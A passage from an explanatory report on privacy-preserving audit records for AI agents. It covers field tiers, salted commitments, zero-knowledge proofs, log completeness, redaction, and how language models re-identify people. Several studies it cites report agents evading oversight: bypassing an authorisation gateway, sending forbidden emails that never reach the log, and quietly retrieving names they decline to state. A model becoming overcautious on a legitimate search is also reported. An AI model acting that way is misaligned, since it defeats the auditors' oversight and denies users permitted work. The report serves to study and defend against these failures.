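The system checks each action before the agent takes it and writes the decision to a permanent ledger. To decide whether the agent may email outside the company, the system needs the recipient's domain but not the recipient's name. The ledger must let an auditor verify later what the agent tried to do, but it need not contain the details. Oswal therefore sorts the fields of each action into three tiers. If whole actions were sorted instead, an office that classed all emails as sensitive could have no rule about recipients, and one that classed them as harmless would disclose every subject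 line.

| Tier | Which fields belong in it | What leaves the agent's own environment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule may need the field, and it identifies no person or record | The raw value | The size of an email |
| Derived | A rule may need the field, but the raw value identifies someone | A less specific value computed from it | The recipient's address |
| Payload | No rule has a legitimate use for the field | Nothing | The subject line |

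Oswal calls the functions that compute the less specific values projections. There are five, and each still reveals something.

| Projection | What it keeps | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient_domain` | The part of an email address after the @ sign | The recipient's organisation, which may be very small |
| `payee_known` | Yes or no: is the payee on an approved list? | Only that answer |
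| `endpoint_host` | The name of the outside service the agent contacted | The subject matter, if the service is a specialist medical one |
| `endpoint_path_template` | The form of a web address, such as `/v1/patients/{id}/records` | A username in the address, which looks like an ordinary word |
| `resource_path_prefix` | The folder a file is in, without the file's name | The kind of record, if the folder is called "patients" |

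The software on the agent's side computes a SHA-256 hash of the action's full, original details before it applies any projection. Oswal calls this hash the digest, and the ledger stores it next to the projected values. An auditor who later obtains the original details can hash them and check whether the result matches the digest.

The software hashes each full entry before reducing it because classifications can change. If the office decides next year that file names are too revealing, it can move them to a stricter tier without affecting any old digest. If the software hashed the reduced version instead, an auditor would need to know which classification applied on the date of each entry.

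In Oswal's worked example, an agent emails "Jane.Doe@Customer.COM" with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary". Apart from the digest, the only details of the email that leave the agent's environment are the domain `customer.com`, the size of the message and the number of attachments. An auditor could use these to check a rule about where email may be sent, but not to establish whether the letting agent deceived a tenant about a deposit, because the digest in this example covers the message's length but not its text. If an office wants to prove later what its agent wrote, the digest must also cover the text or a hash of it.

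By default, the software treats unclassified fields as payload and drops any field whose projection it doesn't recognise. Forgetting to classify a field therefore leads to a rule that never matches rather than a leak.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If an administrator moves the subject line from payload to policy, every later subject line goes into the ledger, and nobody is alerted because no action is refused. Oswal's remedy is to let the organisation running the agent set a limit that can only reduce what leaves. The limit is off by default, and Oswal has no evidence on how often people turn it on.

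**Who computes each fact.** Keeping the details away from the server that writes the ledger means that somebody else must compute facts about them. Oswal's principle is that the party computing a fact should be one that can't lie about it undetectably. The system applies it in different ways to three facts:

- The software on the agent's side computes the digest, because nobody else has the original details. It could hash false ones, so the ledger records which authenticated program supplied the digest.
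- The server alone records the definition of the action, including its fields and their tiers. It rejects any request in which the agent's side tries to supply that definition, since a false one would look genuine for ever.
- Both sides hash the classification rules that they believe applied. The server compares the results, and a mismatch goes into the ledger.

Oswal accepts that trusting the agent's side with the digest is a real concession, but argues that an organisation that forged a digest would be forging evidence about itself. The argument is weak for an office under investigation, which may have good reason to forge such evidence. A tenant could not detect the forgery, because only the office has the original details.

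Of the 19 fields Oswal counts in five types of action, 8 (42%) never cross in raw form. Six of these are derived and two are payload, while the other 11 are in the policy tier. The eight include the recipient, the payee and the subject line, which matter most for privacy. Oswal is one of the system's builders, and the count comes from the builders' own reference set, so it could be quite different for another organisation's agents. The system runs only in a few private pilots. The builders had not released the code for the projections when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not test them.

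### The record number that survived

The builders reported that their first version of `resource_path_prefix` failed a test. It kept the whole path to a file and replaced only the parts that looked like identifiers, such as a string of digits. The sample name "patient-record-778812" mixes words and digits, so the function didn't treat it as an identifier and passed it on with the patient's number intact.

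One of their tests caught the leak because it searched the entire output for the number, not just the expected field. The builders then changed the function to discard the last part of every path. As a result, rules can no longer distinguish a spreadsheet from a letter in the same folder, but the function no longer has to recognise every form an identifier might take in a file name.

Folder names higher up the path have the same weakness. If the letting office keeps a folder for each tenant and labels it with the tenant's name, the name will pass through because it looks like any other word. The office would have to number its folders or drop that level of the path too.

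### Guessing what a digest hides

An auditor who has a copy of an email can confirm that it matches the digest in the ledger. Anyone else who can read the ledger can run the same check on as many guesses at the email's text as they like.

Suppose the agent sends a standard text message about late rent, and the only detail that a reader of the ledger doesn't know is a ten-digit phone number. A program can find the number without breaking SHA-256, by hashing each of the ten billion possibilities until one matches. At a million hashes a second, trying them all takes 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. At a billion a second, which a single modern graphics card can do, it takes ten seconds.

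People who know the office need far fewer guesses. A former clerk with a list of 2,000 names and 100 likely subject lines has 200,000 combinations to try. The projected values in the ledger also help, since they reveal the domain of the address. But Oswal's digest covers all the details of an action together, so a guess must get every one right. If the email had an attachment that the guesser has never seen, the search becomes hopeless. Still, the tenant's privacy shouldn't depend on whether the agent attached a file.

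Digests also reveal repetition. If the agent sends the same reminder to the same number every month and no other detail changes, the digest is the same each time. For this reason, *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) warns that hashes can serve as identifiers that link records.

**Adding a salt.** The standard remedy is to join a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing:

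$$c = H(s \,\|\, v)$$

The value is $v$, the salt is $s$, and $c$ is a commitment, a short code that fixes the value without revealing it. If the salt is 32 secret random bytes, someone who guesses the right phone number can't confirm it without also guessing the right salt out of $2^{256}$ possibilities. If the office uses a new salt each time, two messages to the same tenant also get unrelated commitments.

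Merkle trees need salts too. In the toy example, the auditor received the hash of entry 4 to check entry 3. If entry 4 had been a standard message with one unknown phone number, the auditor could have found the number by guessing.

A million salts take up only 32 megabytes, but deciding who keeps them is difficult. The office has to store them apart from the ledger, since anyone who has both can again guess what an entry contains and check the guess. If the office loses a salt, nobody can check the entry it belongs to. An auditor who obtained the email from the tenant could check it against Oswal's digest without the office's help, but would need the office to supply the salt to check it against a salted commitment. An office with something to hide could claim to have lost the salt. The office could address that concern by depositing a copy of the salts with an independent party, who would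 then have to protect them.

With salts, the office can also open part of an entry. It can commit to each field separately, using a different salt for each, and build a Merkle tree from the commitments. To show where the arrears report went, it would reveal the recipient's domain and the salt for that field, and keep the subject line hidden. Oswal's design can't do this, because an auditor needs every detail of the action to recompute the single digest.

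### Erasing an entry without breaking the log

If a tenant uses the legal right to erasure, the office can delete the text and its salt and leave the commitment in place. Auditors can still verify the chain, but without the salt, no one can check a guess at the deleted text against the commitment. Several recent systems use encryption for a similar purpose.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls and encrypts the messages, arguments and results it stores. The hash chain covers the decisions and the hashes of the content, but not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted text and adds an entry recording this, and the chain stays intact.

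Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key so that no copy of the data remains readable. In aiAuthZ, however, all the stored text shares one master key, so the office couldn't destroy the key for one tenant alone. Anyone with the key and an old backup could still read the email. The content hashes also remain in the log, and Kodathala describes no salt for them, so someone could still guess a short message.

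The Agent Flight Recorder uses a separate key for each event. A master secret produces a key for each batch of events, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch, and the epoch key produces the event keys:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, $t$ identifies the epoch, and $i$ identifies the event. For an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand, the office hands over three keys, which can't be used to derive any others. This protection lasts only while the auditor and the office cooperate. A court that obtains an epoch key can open every event in that epoch.

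Deriving keys this way also makes data harder to erase. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the office can compute the key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the office must destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same logic, destroying the epoch key isn't enough while the office still has the master secret. An office that expects to erase individual tenants' data would do better to give each event its own random key and store those keys separately.

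In this system, protecting the log's integrity takes little computing time, storage or money. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds more. At those rates, the letting office's million entries a month would need about six minutes of computing and half a gigabyte of storage. Publishing a checkpoint for each batch on an inexpensive blockchain network would cost about $23 at the paper's assumed fees. The office could avoid this cost by giving the checkpoints to its auditor instead.

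None of the tested configurations included encryption, so the overhead of the privacy features is unknown. The recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy. This avoids storing another copy of the tenant's diagnosis, but it removes evidence that an auditor might need when the agent is suspected of deceiving someone.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a design closer to what the letting office needs. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, checks every call against a signed authorisation. It records sensitive arguments as hash commitments, which the office can open later if an investigation requires it. Racioppi's description of the log doesn't specify salts. The system is still being built, and the paper includes a plan for measuring its speed and completeness but no results.

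**Redactable signatures.** An ordinary digital signature fails if anyone removes a word from the document. Redactable signatures, which cryptographers have developed since the early 2000s, still verify after the holder removes certain parts. One way to build them is to sign the root of a tree of salted commitments. To hide a field, the holder replaces its text with its commitment, which leaves the root unchanged. The office could sign a full incident record once, then give the outside evaluator a version without health details and the regulator a fuller one.

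Oswal points out that a signer of this kind has already received the private data, whereas field tiers stop the data from reaching the ledger. Because the two methods work at different stages, an office could use both.

A redacted record can have a valid signature even if the redaction missed something. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a signed statement that a program found a secret at a certain place in an agent's record and removed it. In a test, the program removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine decoys alone. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the statement would be just as valid if the program had missed a fifteenth type.

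### Proving that the agent obeyed a rule without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which agents prove that a private number is within a limit.

Suppose the letting agent may pay a plumber at most €500 without approval. The software that holds the invoice commits to the amount $v$ using a random number $r$, which does the job of a salt:

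$$C = vG + rH$$

$G$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Since the limit is public, anyone can compute a commitment to the difference between the limit and the amount:

$$500G - C = (500 - v)G - rH$$

The software then proves that the hidden difference is between 0 and $2^{32}-1$. If the invoice is for €450, the difference is 50 and the proof succeeds. If it is for €620, the difference is −120, which wraps round in this arithmetic to a number far outside the permitted range, so the software can't produce a valid proof. Somebody other than the agent must set the limit, or a compromised agent could choose a higher one.

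In Gopalakrishna's tests on one ordinary processor, such a proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to verify. More complicated statements take longer to prove. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports 174 to 750 milliseconds to produce a proof that an agent's recorded output closely matches what the model produces when run again on the same input, and about 1.3 milliseconds to verify it.

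The proof applies to the number the software committed to, which may not be the number the bank paid. If the software commits to €450 but the agent pays €620, the proof still verifies. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than speed and suggests that the system holding the original data should produce the commitment. Secure hardware could instead certify which program read the value, but Gopalakrishna tested this only with a simulated certifying authority.

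Zero-knowledge proofs also work only for rules that a program can check exactly, such as payment limits and lists of approved recipients. Oswal would like to use them to prove that a projected value, such as a domain, comes from the details behind the digest. But proving operations on text takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to wait for the result before it can act.

### Events that never reached the log

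These methods cover only recorded events, so none of them proves that the log is complete. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In one case, an agent sends three permitted emails and logs all three. In the other, it also sends a forbidden fourth email but doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so every hash, signature and checkpoint verifies in both, and checking the log alone can't distinguish them.

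To illustrate the problem, Zhao describes an invented firm whose signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, although the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent broke a rule, because a person using the same account might have sent the fourth email.

The builders of these systems mostly acknowledge that their logs may be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Zhang's system records every action it accepts but by default leaves out those it rejects, so an auditor would not see that an agent had tried 50 times to open a forbidden folder. Racioppi claims that Mandato's log would be complete because tools would accept connections only from the proxy, but concedes that a dishonest operator could suppress entries before the next checkpoint.

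Kodathala's tests show that an agent can easily bypass such a gateway. When the software running the agent kept its own built-in tools for files, commands and the web, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

To detect an omission, an auditor needs a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate process that logs every request to the model and every reply, and a program that checks this log and the agent's own record against each other. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the agent software's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the outside log exposed all 28. Simply giving a reader the outside log did not improve the reader's answers, so the program's comparison was essential.

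For the letting office, this solution would weaken the tenants' privacy. Requests to the model contain the emails the agent is working on, so the outside log would be a second full copy of the tenants' correspondence. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. To check the arrears report, the office could use its mail server's delivery log, reduced to the time, the message number, the recipient's domain and a code for each attachment. Every delivery from the agent's account should match an email in the agent's log, and vice versa. This comparison would not show whether the agent had opened a medical file without logging it, so the office would also need the file server's list of the files the agent opened.

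## Redacting records, and how redacted people are identified again

A fixed rule can reduce an email address to its domain, but no fixed rule can redact the body of the email, because the tenant's diagnosis and the details that identify her could be in any sentence. If an auditor needs to read messages, reasoning text or memory entries, the office first has to find the revealing passages, replace them and check the result.

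### Finding, replacing and checking

The simplest way to find personal details is to search for patterns, such as the format of a phone number. This is fast, but names have no fixed format, and *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) notes that patterns work less well when the meaning depends on context. Entity recognisers are models trained on text with the names and places marked, and they can find names that were not in that text. Microsoft's Presidio, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as the current state of practice in companies, combines patterns with an entity recogniser.

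A language model can also read a whole conversation and list the passages to remove. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) tests this approach on tutoring sessions. In principle, the model could catch a phrase like "the widow above the bakery", which identifies someone without naming them.

OpenAI (2026) released a detector called Privacy Filter in April. Its developers retrained a small language model to label tokens instead of writing text. The model estimates how likely each token is to belong to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the filter marks a street address as one passage instead of several fragments. Users can adjust this step to catch more personal details, but the filter then removes more harmless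 text too.

None of the filter's eight categories covers health. Even if it worked perfectly on the tenant's email, it would remove her name and phone number but leave the mention of her chemotherapy. The office would have to retrain the filter or add another detector to hide her illness.

Any detector the office uses has to read the original text. *SurrogateShield* warns that a cloud redaction service therefore receives the data it is supposed to protect. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so the office could redact its records without sending them to another company.

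The office then either deletes each passage or replaces it with a placeholder that gives only its type, a code used every time that person appears, or less specific wording.

The last step is to check the redacted text for personal details that were missed. A program can search all of it for names the office already knows, including encoded versions, and a person can read a sample. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* filtered its traces automatically and then inspected every one it released, which is feasible for a test set but not for 10,000 tasks a month. The office should also check that it hasn't removed too much, since a program that deleted everything would leave no personal details behind. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures both how many personal details the software finds and how many ordinary business terms survive.

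### One memory entry, redacted four ways

Suppose the letting agent's memory contains this entry: "Nora Byrne in flat 12 is having chemotherapy until June, so expect late rent. Her daughter Aoife will ring." The table shows four redacted versions.

| Method | Redacted entry | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "… is having chemotherapy …, so expect late rent. …" | The agent stored someone's illness and linked it to rent | Whether the entry also recorded a third person |
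| Typed placeholders | "PERSON in ADDRESS is having chemotherapy until DATE, so expect late rent. Her daughter PERSON will ring." | The agent also stored an address, a date and a relative's name | Whether another entry concerns the same tenant |
| Consistent codes | "Tenant 0417 in property 031 is having chemotherapy until June, so expect late rent. Her daughter, contact 0733, will ring." | Whether the agent later used the entry in a reference for the same tenant | Whether the agent confused two similar names |
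| Generalisation | "A tenant has a health problem for some months, so expect late rent. A relative will ring." | The agent stored health information for a purpose connected with rent | Whether it recorded the illness and the date correctly |

The first three versions hide the ill person's identity but leave the diagnosis visible. A reader who already knows that the tenant in flat 12 has a daughter called Aoife and has been paying late could still work out who is ill. Only generalisation hides the diagnosis, but it also removes the detail an auditor would need to check the entry against the tenant's email.

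The office can combine methods by replacing the tenant's name with a code and the diagnosis with a general description, as in "Tenant 0417 has a health problem, so expect late rent." An auditor can then follow how the agent treats one tenant across several tasks without seeing the diagnosis. An audit of how often the agent stores health information needlessly requires only the general description, not the code.

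### Why consistent codes make people easier to find

Suppose tenant 0417 reports a broken lift in January, pays late in March and asks for a reference in May. Because the tenant has the same code in every record, the auditor can see that the agent mentioned the late payment in the reference but left out the reason for it.

The code also helps anyone trying to find out who the tenant is. Say one record shows that she lives in a building with a lift, which is true of one in ten of the 2,000 people in the office's records. Another shows that she works nights (one in 20), and a third that she has a child at university (one in 25). Separately, these details leave 200, 100 and 80 candidates. If they are independent of one another, the number of people who match all three by chance is

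$$2{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times \tfrac{1}{25} = 0.4$$

With less than one chance match expected, anyone who fits all three details is quite likely to be the tenant.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much easier people are to identify as such details accumulate. They took 9,781 Reddit users and split each user's posts into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised film forums. Language models then tried to match the profiles, with the confidence threshold set so that 90% of guesses would be right. The system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

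Using new codes for each audit question limits the problem. Using new codes for each task is even safer, and it is enough to show whether the agent mixed up two people in that task. A reader can then connect records from different tasks only through details in the text.

### How much a detector misses

Suppose a month's records mention 2,000 people an average of 15 times each, and a detector finds 99% of those 30,000 mentions and misses 300. If the misses are random, the chance of catching every mention of a person who appears 15 times is $0.99^{15}$, or about 86%. Roughly 280 people would still be named at least once.

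Consistent codes make each of these misses more serious. If Nora Byrne's name remains in one sentence and the next sentence calls her tenant 0417, a reader can attach the name to every record that uses the code. In the worst case, the 300 missed mentions would let a reader identify those 280 people in all of their roughly 4,200 mentions.

However, OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. At the extreme, the 300 misses could be every mention of 20 tenants whose names the detector never recognises. The overall detection rate would still be 99%, but those tenants would have no protection. The office should therefore test its detector on names like those of its tenants.

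OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 98.04% of the personal details in a large multilingual benchmark, and that 94.04% of the passages it marked were personal details. At those rates, it would miss about 590 of the letting office's mentions and wrongly remove about 1,900 other passages. The benchmark consists of artificial text, so the filter may do worse on hurried emails full of nicknames and misspellings.

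Agent records are even harder to redact. Redaction methods need to be tested separately on reasoning text, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares rules, a simple classifier, an entity recogniser and a language model on it, giving more weight to the details that would do most harm if they leaked. In tool calls, a name may be inside a web address or an encoded block of data, where software trained on ordinary sentences doesn't recognise it.

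### What redaction costs an investigator

Xu and colleagues used the same redacted traces to measure how well faults could be repaired and how easily customers could be identified. They built three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults in 210 of 240 runs. In some of those runs, the workflow returned another customer's records. One program read a redacted trace, proposed a repair and reran the workflow to check whether the output was correct. An attacking program tried to identify the customer from the same trace, given a list of 32 candidates.

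| What the recipient gets | Correct outputs in 210 faulty runs | Customer's full identifier still recoverable, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 210 | 240 |
| Redaction by patterns | 140 | 163 |
| Identity fields removed | 140 | 226 |
| Presidio with default settings | 184 | 235 |
| Technical measurements only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| New codes for each run | 210 | 0 |

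Twenty of the faulty runs had correct outputs without any repair, so the lowest possible score was about 20. Pattern-based redaction removed the two names that the program had to compare to see that the records belonged to the wrong customer, yet it left an encoded email address in a notification. The program found all 60 faults involving another customer's data in the full traces, but none of them in the traces redacted this way.

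A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belong to the customer who was asked for". Trusted software that can see the names makes the comparison and passes on only the answer. In the letting office, it could compare the subject of a reference with the tenant who received it and report "different people". The auditor would then know, without seeing either name, that the agent had disclosed one tenant's reference to another.

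The zeros in the table may overstate the protection, because Xu and colleagues designed the codes to cover the same formats that the attacking program searched, and a real trace might contain others. When the attacker also knew how many rows of data each customer had, it could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of 15 methods the researchers had used. Removing the counts that identified customers from the version with comparison facts stopped this attack without losing any repairs.

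Comparison facts also suit some investigators better than others. The program in the table used much the same vocabulary as the facts, so Xu and colleagues independently wrote a second program and gave it 42 faulty runs. It succeeded on all 42 with codes and on 39 with comparison facts. In one of the three failures, the facts included a difference between two totals that was only a side effect of selecting the wrong customer, and the program couldn't choose between two repairs. An auditor with codes can also make comparisons that the office didn't think to prepare.

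### Evidence of authorship, and evidence of misconduct

Some evidence survives redaction almost intact. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing, a way to tell which of several agents wrote each part of a text when the logs are missing. Each agent has a secret key, which the software uses to slightly shift the agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can later test which one best fits each passage.

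With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Nian and colleagues then replaced names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders. Accuracy barely changed in seven of nine arrangements and fell slightly in the other two, both of which had six agents. This makes sense because the signal is spread over all the words, and placeholders replace only a few of them.

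The test shows that an auditor can still establish who wrote what, but not whether the auditor could tell that a message was false or broke an instruction. For example, the method could attribute the message about the tenant's deposit to the correspondence agent, but the auditor would still need the inspection report to judge whether the message was deceptive. The method also requires every agent to add the signal honestly, and it is less accurate when text is rewritten. Translating the text into Chinese and back cut accuracy by more than five percentage points.

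In another experiment, Nian and colleagues gave a small model records of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible. With the agents' names in place, three ways of asking gave the right answer 35% to 54% of the time. Without the names, the best was right 4% of the time and the other two 0%. An entity recogniser might well mistake an agent called "Clara" for a person and remove the name, so the office should list its agents' names as exceptions.

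A redacted trace can also keep most of its fields and still be hard to audit. In *REDACT*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) set out to publish agents' traces without revealing a company's private methods, such as its formulas and thresholds. One model lists the items to protect, and another rewrites the trace in more general terms while keeping the final answers, the tools used and the order of events. In tests on 75 specialised tasks, the rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the fields that matter for auditing, but still contained 29.4% of the protected items.

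Two people rated 50 of these traces for usefulness to an auditor, and the average was 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, a score of 5 or 6 meant a reader could roughly tell what the agent did but not locate specific errors, and 7 or 8 meant the main steps were clear with some details missing. Counting the surviving fields therefore makes the traces look more useful than the raters judged them to be.

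RedAct would also need changes before an overseer could rely on it. It has the rewriting model leave no visible sign of redaction, so an auditor can't distinguish the agent's own words from a replacement. It also inserts harmless steps that the agent never took, such as a check of the computer's settings with an invented result, to help a company recognise copies of its traces. These steps would be false evidence in an audit record, though they may be acceptable in a published example. The office should mark every replacement and add no invented steps.

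None of these experiments tested whether an auditor can detect deliberate misconduct in redacted records. The wrong-customer faults come closest, since an agent that returns another customer's records has broken an important rule. But researchers planted those faults, and the program that looked for them was set up to find those kinds. No one has yet measured how much redaction reduces the chance of catching an agent that misleads a tenant or hides a mistake from the office.

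### Finding people whose names are gone

Removing every name may not hide who someone is. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave a language model with web search the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. The model matched six of them to specific publications. Some of these had several authors, so the match only narrowed down who the scientist might be, but others were single-author dissertations. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

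Li reported the result to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The scientists' colleagues had not consented, yet some of the interviews implied criticism of them. A reader who identifies a scientist may be able to identify those colleagues too.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 interviews from the same collection. It named 11 scientists and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names to be correct. Neither study could fully confirm its matches because the true names are secret, so Lermen and colleagues also tested the system on 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers,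 the system named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. People who link their accounts are probably easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interview described. They removed the direct identifiers and tested whether 15 model configurations could name the people. The five best configurations named 47.0% to 48.3% of them. Three models named 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. In six configurations, 89% to 97% of the answers given with high confidence were correct.

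All these people had left traces on the public web, as scientists and forum members tend to. Most tenants leave fewer, so the figures don't predict how many of them a stranger could identify, though a guarantor who runs a local business is easier to find.

Someone who already has a list of candidates can identify a person without searching the web. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known experiment with film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave a model two of a person's ratings, with small errors in the scores and dates, and asked it to find that person's record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time. The original hand-built method succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when it allowed larger differences in dates. With eight ratings, both models and the original method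 found nearly everyone.

The letting office's records concern 2,000 people, and a former clerk or a nosy auditor may have a list of their names. This pool is larger than the one in the Netflix test, but matching has worked in far larger ones. Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 professional profiles. They found 45.1% of the owners at a setting where 99% of the guesses were right, while an older method found 0.1%.

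Ko and colleagues also tested ordinary records of people's searches and chats. From the logs that AOL published in 2006, they selected 40 search histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. A model with web access identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It also identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked. The researchers could check that answer because the conversations came from a research group of at most 12 people. The cases were selected, so they show that identification is possible but not how common it would be in a letting office's logs.

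### An AI auditor may identify people without being asked

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to find out who someone was. Ko and colleagues also tested models without telling them to identify anyone. They built pairs of small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, that had exactly one person in common. They gave models routine work, such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Across three kinds of data, Claude 4.5 pointed out the matching person in 70% to 80% of cases, o4-mini in 25% to 50%, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. All three models are now old, and because the rates differ so much between models, the office would have to test the one it plans to use.

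An AI auditor does similar work, because it compares records and looks for corroboration. Suppose it is checking whether the letting agent described a guarantor accurately. In the redacted record, the guarantor is a retired judge who chairs a sailing club. An auditor with web access can sensibly check those details by searching for them, and the first result may show the guarantor's name and photograph. The auditor's own log then contains the name, and the search company has received a query based on a confidential record.

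The simplest precaution is to run the auditing model without web access and without the office's list of tenants. This will rarely harm the audit, since most questions about the agent's conduct concern the office's own instructions and records. But it doesn't stop a model from recognising a public figure from its training, as the 15% to 28% in Wen and Li's test shows. If a question needs the web, a separate program could look up the fact and return only a yes or no.

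### What the defences achieve, and what they cost

Wen and Li tested several defences against 12 model configurations, on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had already solved. This selection makes the starting rate of 75.1% high, so the comparison between defences matters more than the rates. Wen and Li measured the first two columns of figures, and the last column is a judgement about what each defence would do to an audit.

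| Defence | People named, average over models | Text changed | Likely cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | None | None |
| Masking names, places and organisations with Presidio | 62.0% | 0.42% | Small, unless the question concerns one of them |
| The same, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% | The exact wording is gone |
| Removing passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% | 2.64% | Distinctive facts disappear, including relevant ones |
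| Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% | The record contains false statements |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | None | Some refusals, and no protection from a reader who omits the instruction |

Masking did little because the interviews contained few names. Combinations of ordinary facts, such as a job, a project and a period of years, identified people. After masking, at least one configuration could still name the person in 85.3% of the interviews. An office has to assume that a determined reader will use whichever model works best, so this figure is more relevant than the average.

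Inserting false facts protected people better, and in 44 of the 143 interviews no configuration could name the person. However, some models noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and named the right person anyway. The method is also close to useless for an audit. If the redactor changes the date of an inspection, the auditor may conclude that the agent lied to a tenant when it had told the truth. A false detail can also point to a real person unconnected to the record.

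The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect on average, but while two configurations named nobody, another still named 58.0% of the people. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody but retrieved the right person in 62% of the interviews. An office that uses such an instruction should therefore inspect the searches as well as the reports, which means keeping another log that contains personal data.

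Ko and colleagues measured how a similar instruction affected models' ordinary work. On routine tasks, it cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 77% to 7%, while task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. GPT-5's identification rate fell from 13% to zero, and its task completion from 87% to 77%. When the task was to find a named customer in the other table, Claude 4.5 became so cautious that completion fell from 99% to 45%. Auditors sometimes have a legitimate need for such a search, for example to find every record about a tenant who has complained. The office could run that search with an ordinary program before redaction and give the model only the matching records.

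Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers can prevent these attacks by monitoring how people use their models, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. The office has more control over its own records. It can leave out irrelevant passages, which protects the tenant better than masking them, without depriving the auditor of evidence if they really are irrelevant. For the disputed deposit, it can hand over the agent's message, the inspection report and the matching log entry, with names replaced by codes, and withhold the rest of the tenant's correspondence.

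## Letting software read the records and report only findings

With redaction, a person still reads some version of the record. The office could instead have a program read the originals and give the auditor only its results, such as "the agent repeated health information needlessly in 43 tasks". Nobody would then read the tenant's email about chemotherapy, even in redacted form. How well this protects the tenant depends on what the results reveal, and on whether it matters that a program has read the email.

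### Is a program a recipient?

An analyst has to name the recipient of an information flow to judge it under contextual integrity. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) defines the recipient as "the actor that receives the information", which leaves open whether a program counts as a recipient.

One can argue that software doesn't invade anyone's privacy just by reading the records. A spam filter reads every email a rental office gets, and few tenants would say that the filter knows about their health. Tenants fear gossip, embarrassment and losing their home, which happen only if a person learns something about them or a decision goes against them. A program that counts tasks and keeps nothing else causes none of these harms.

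The argument for counting programs as recipients rests on what they can do with information. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers an AI system that remembers something from one setting and later uses it in another, for example when drafting an email to a colleague. The system had legitimate access to the information, but reusing it still breaks the norms under which the user shared it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) instructs an agent to work out who will read its output before writing anything, and lists "an automated channel" among the possible readers.

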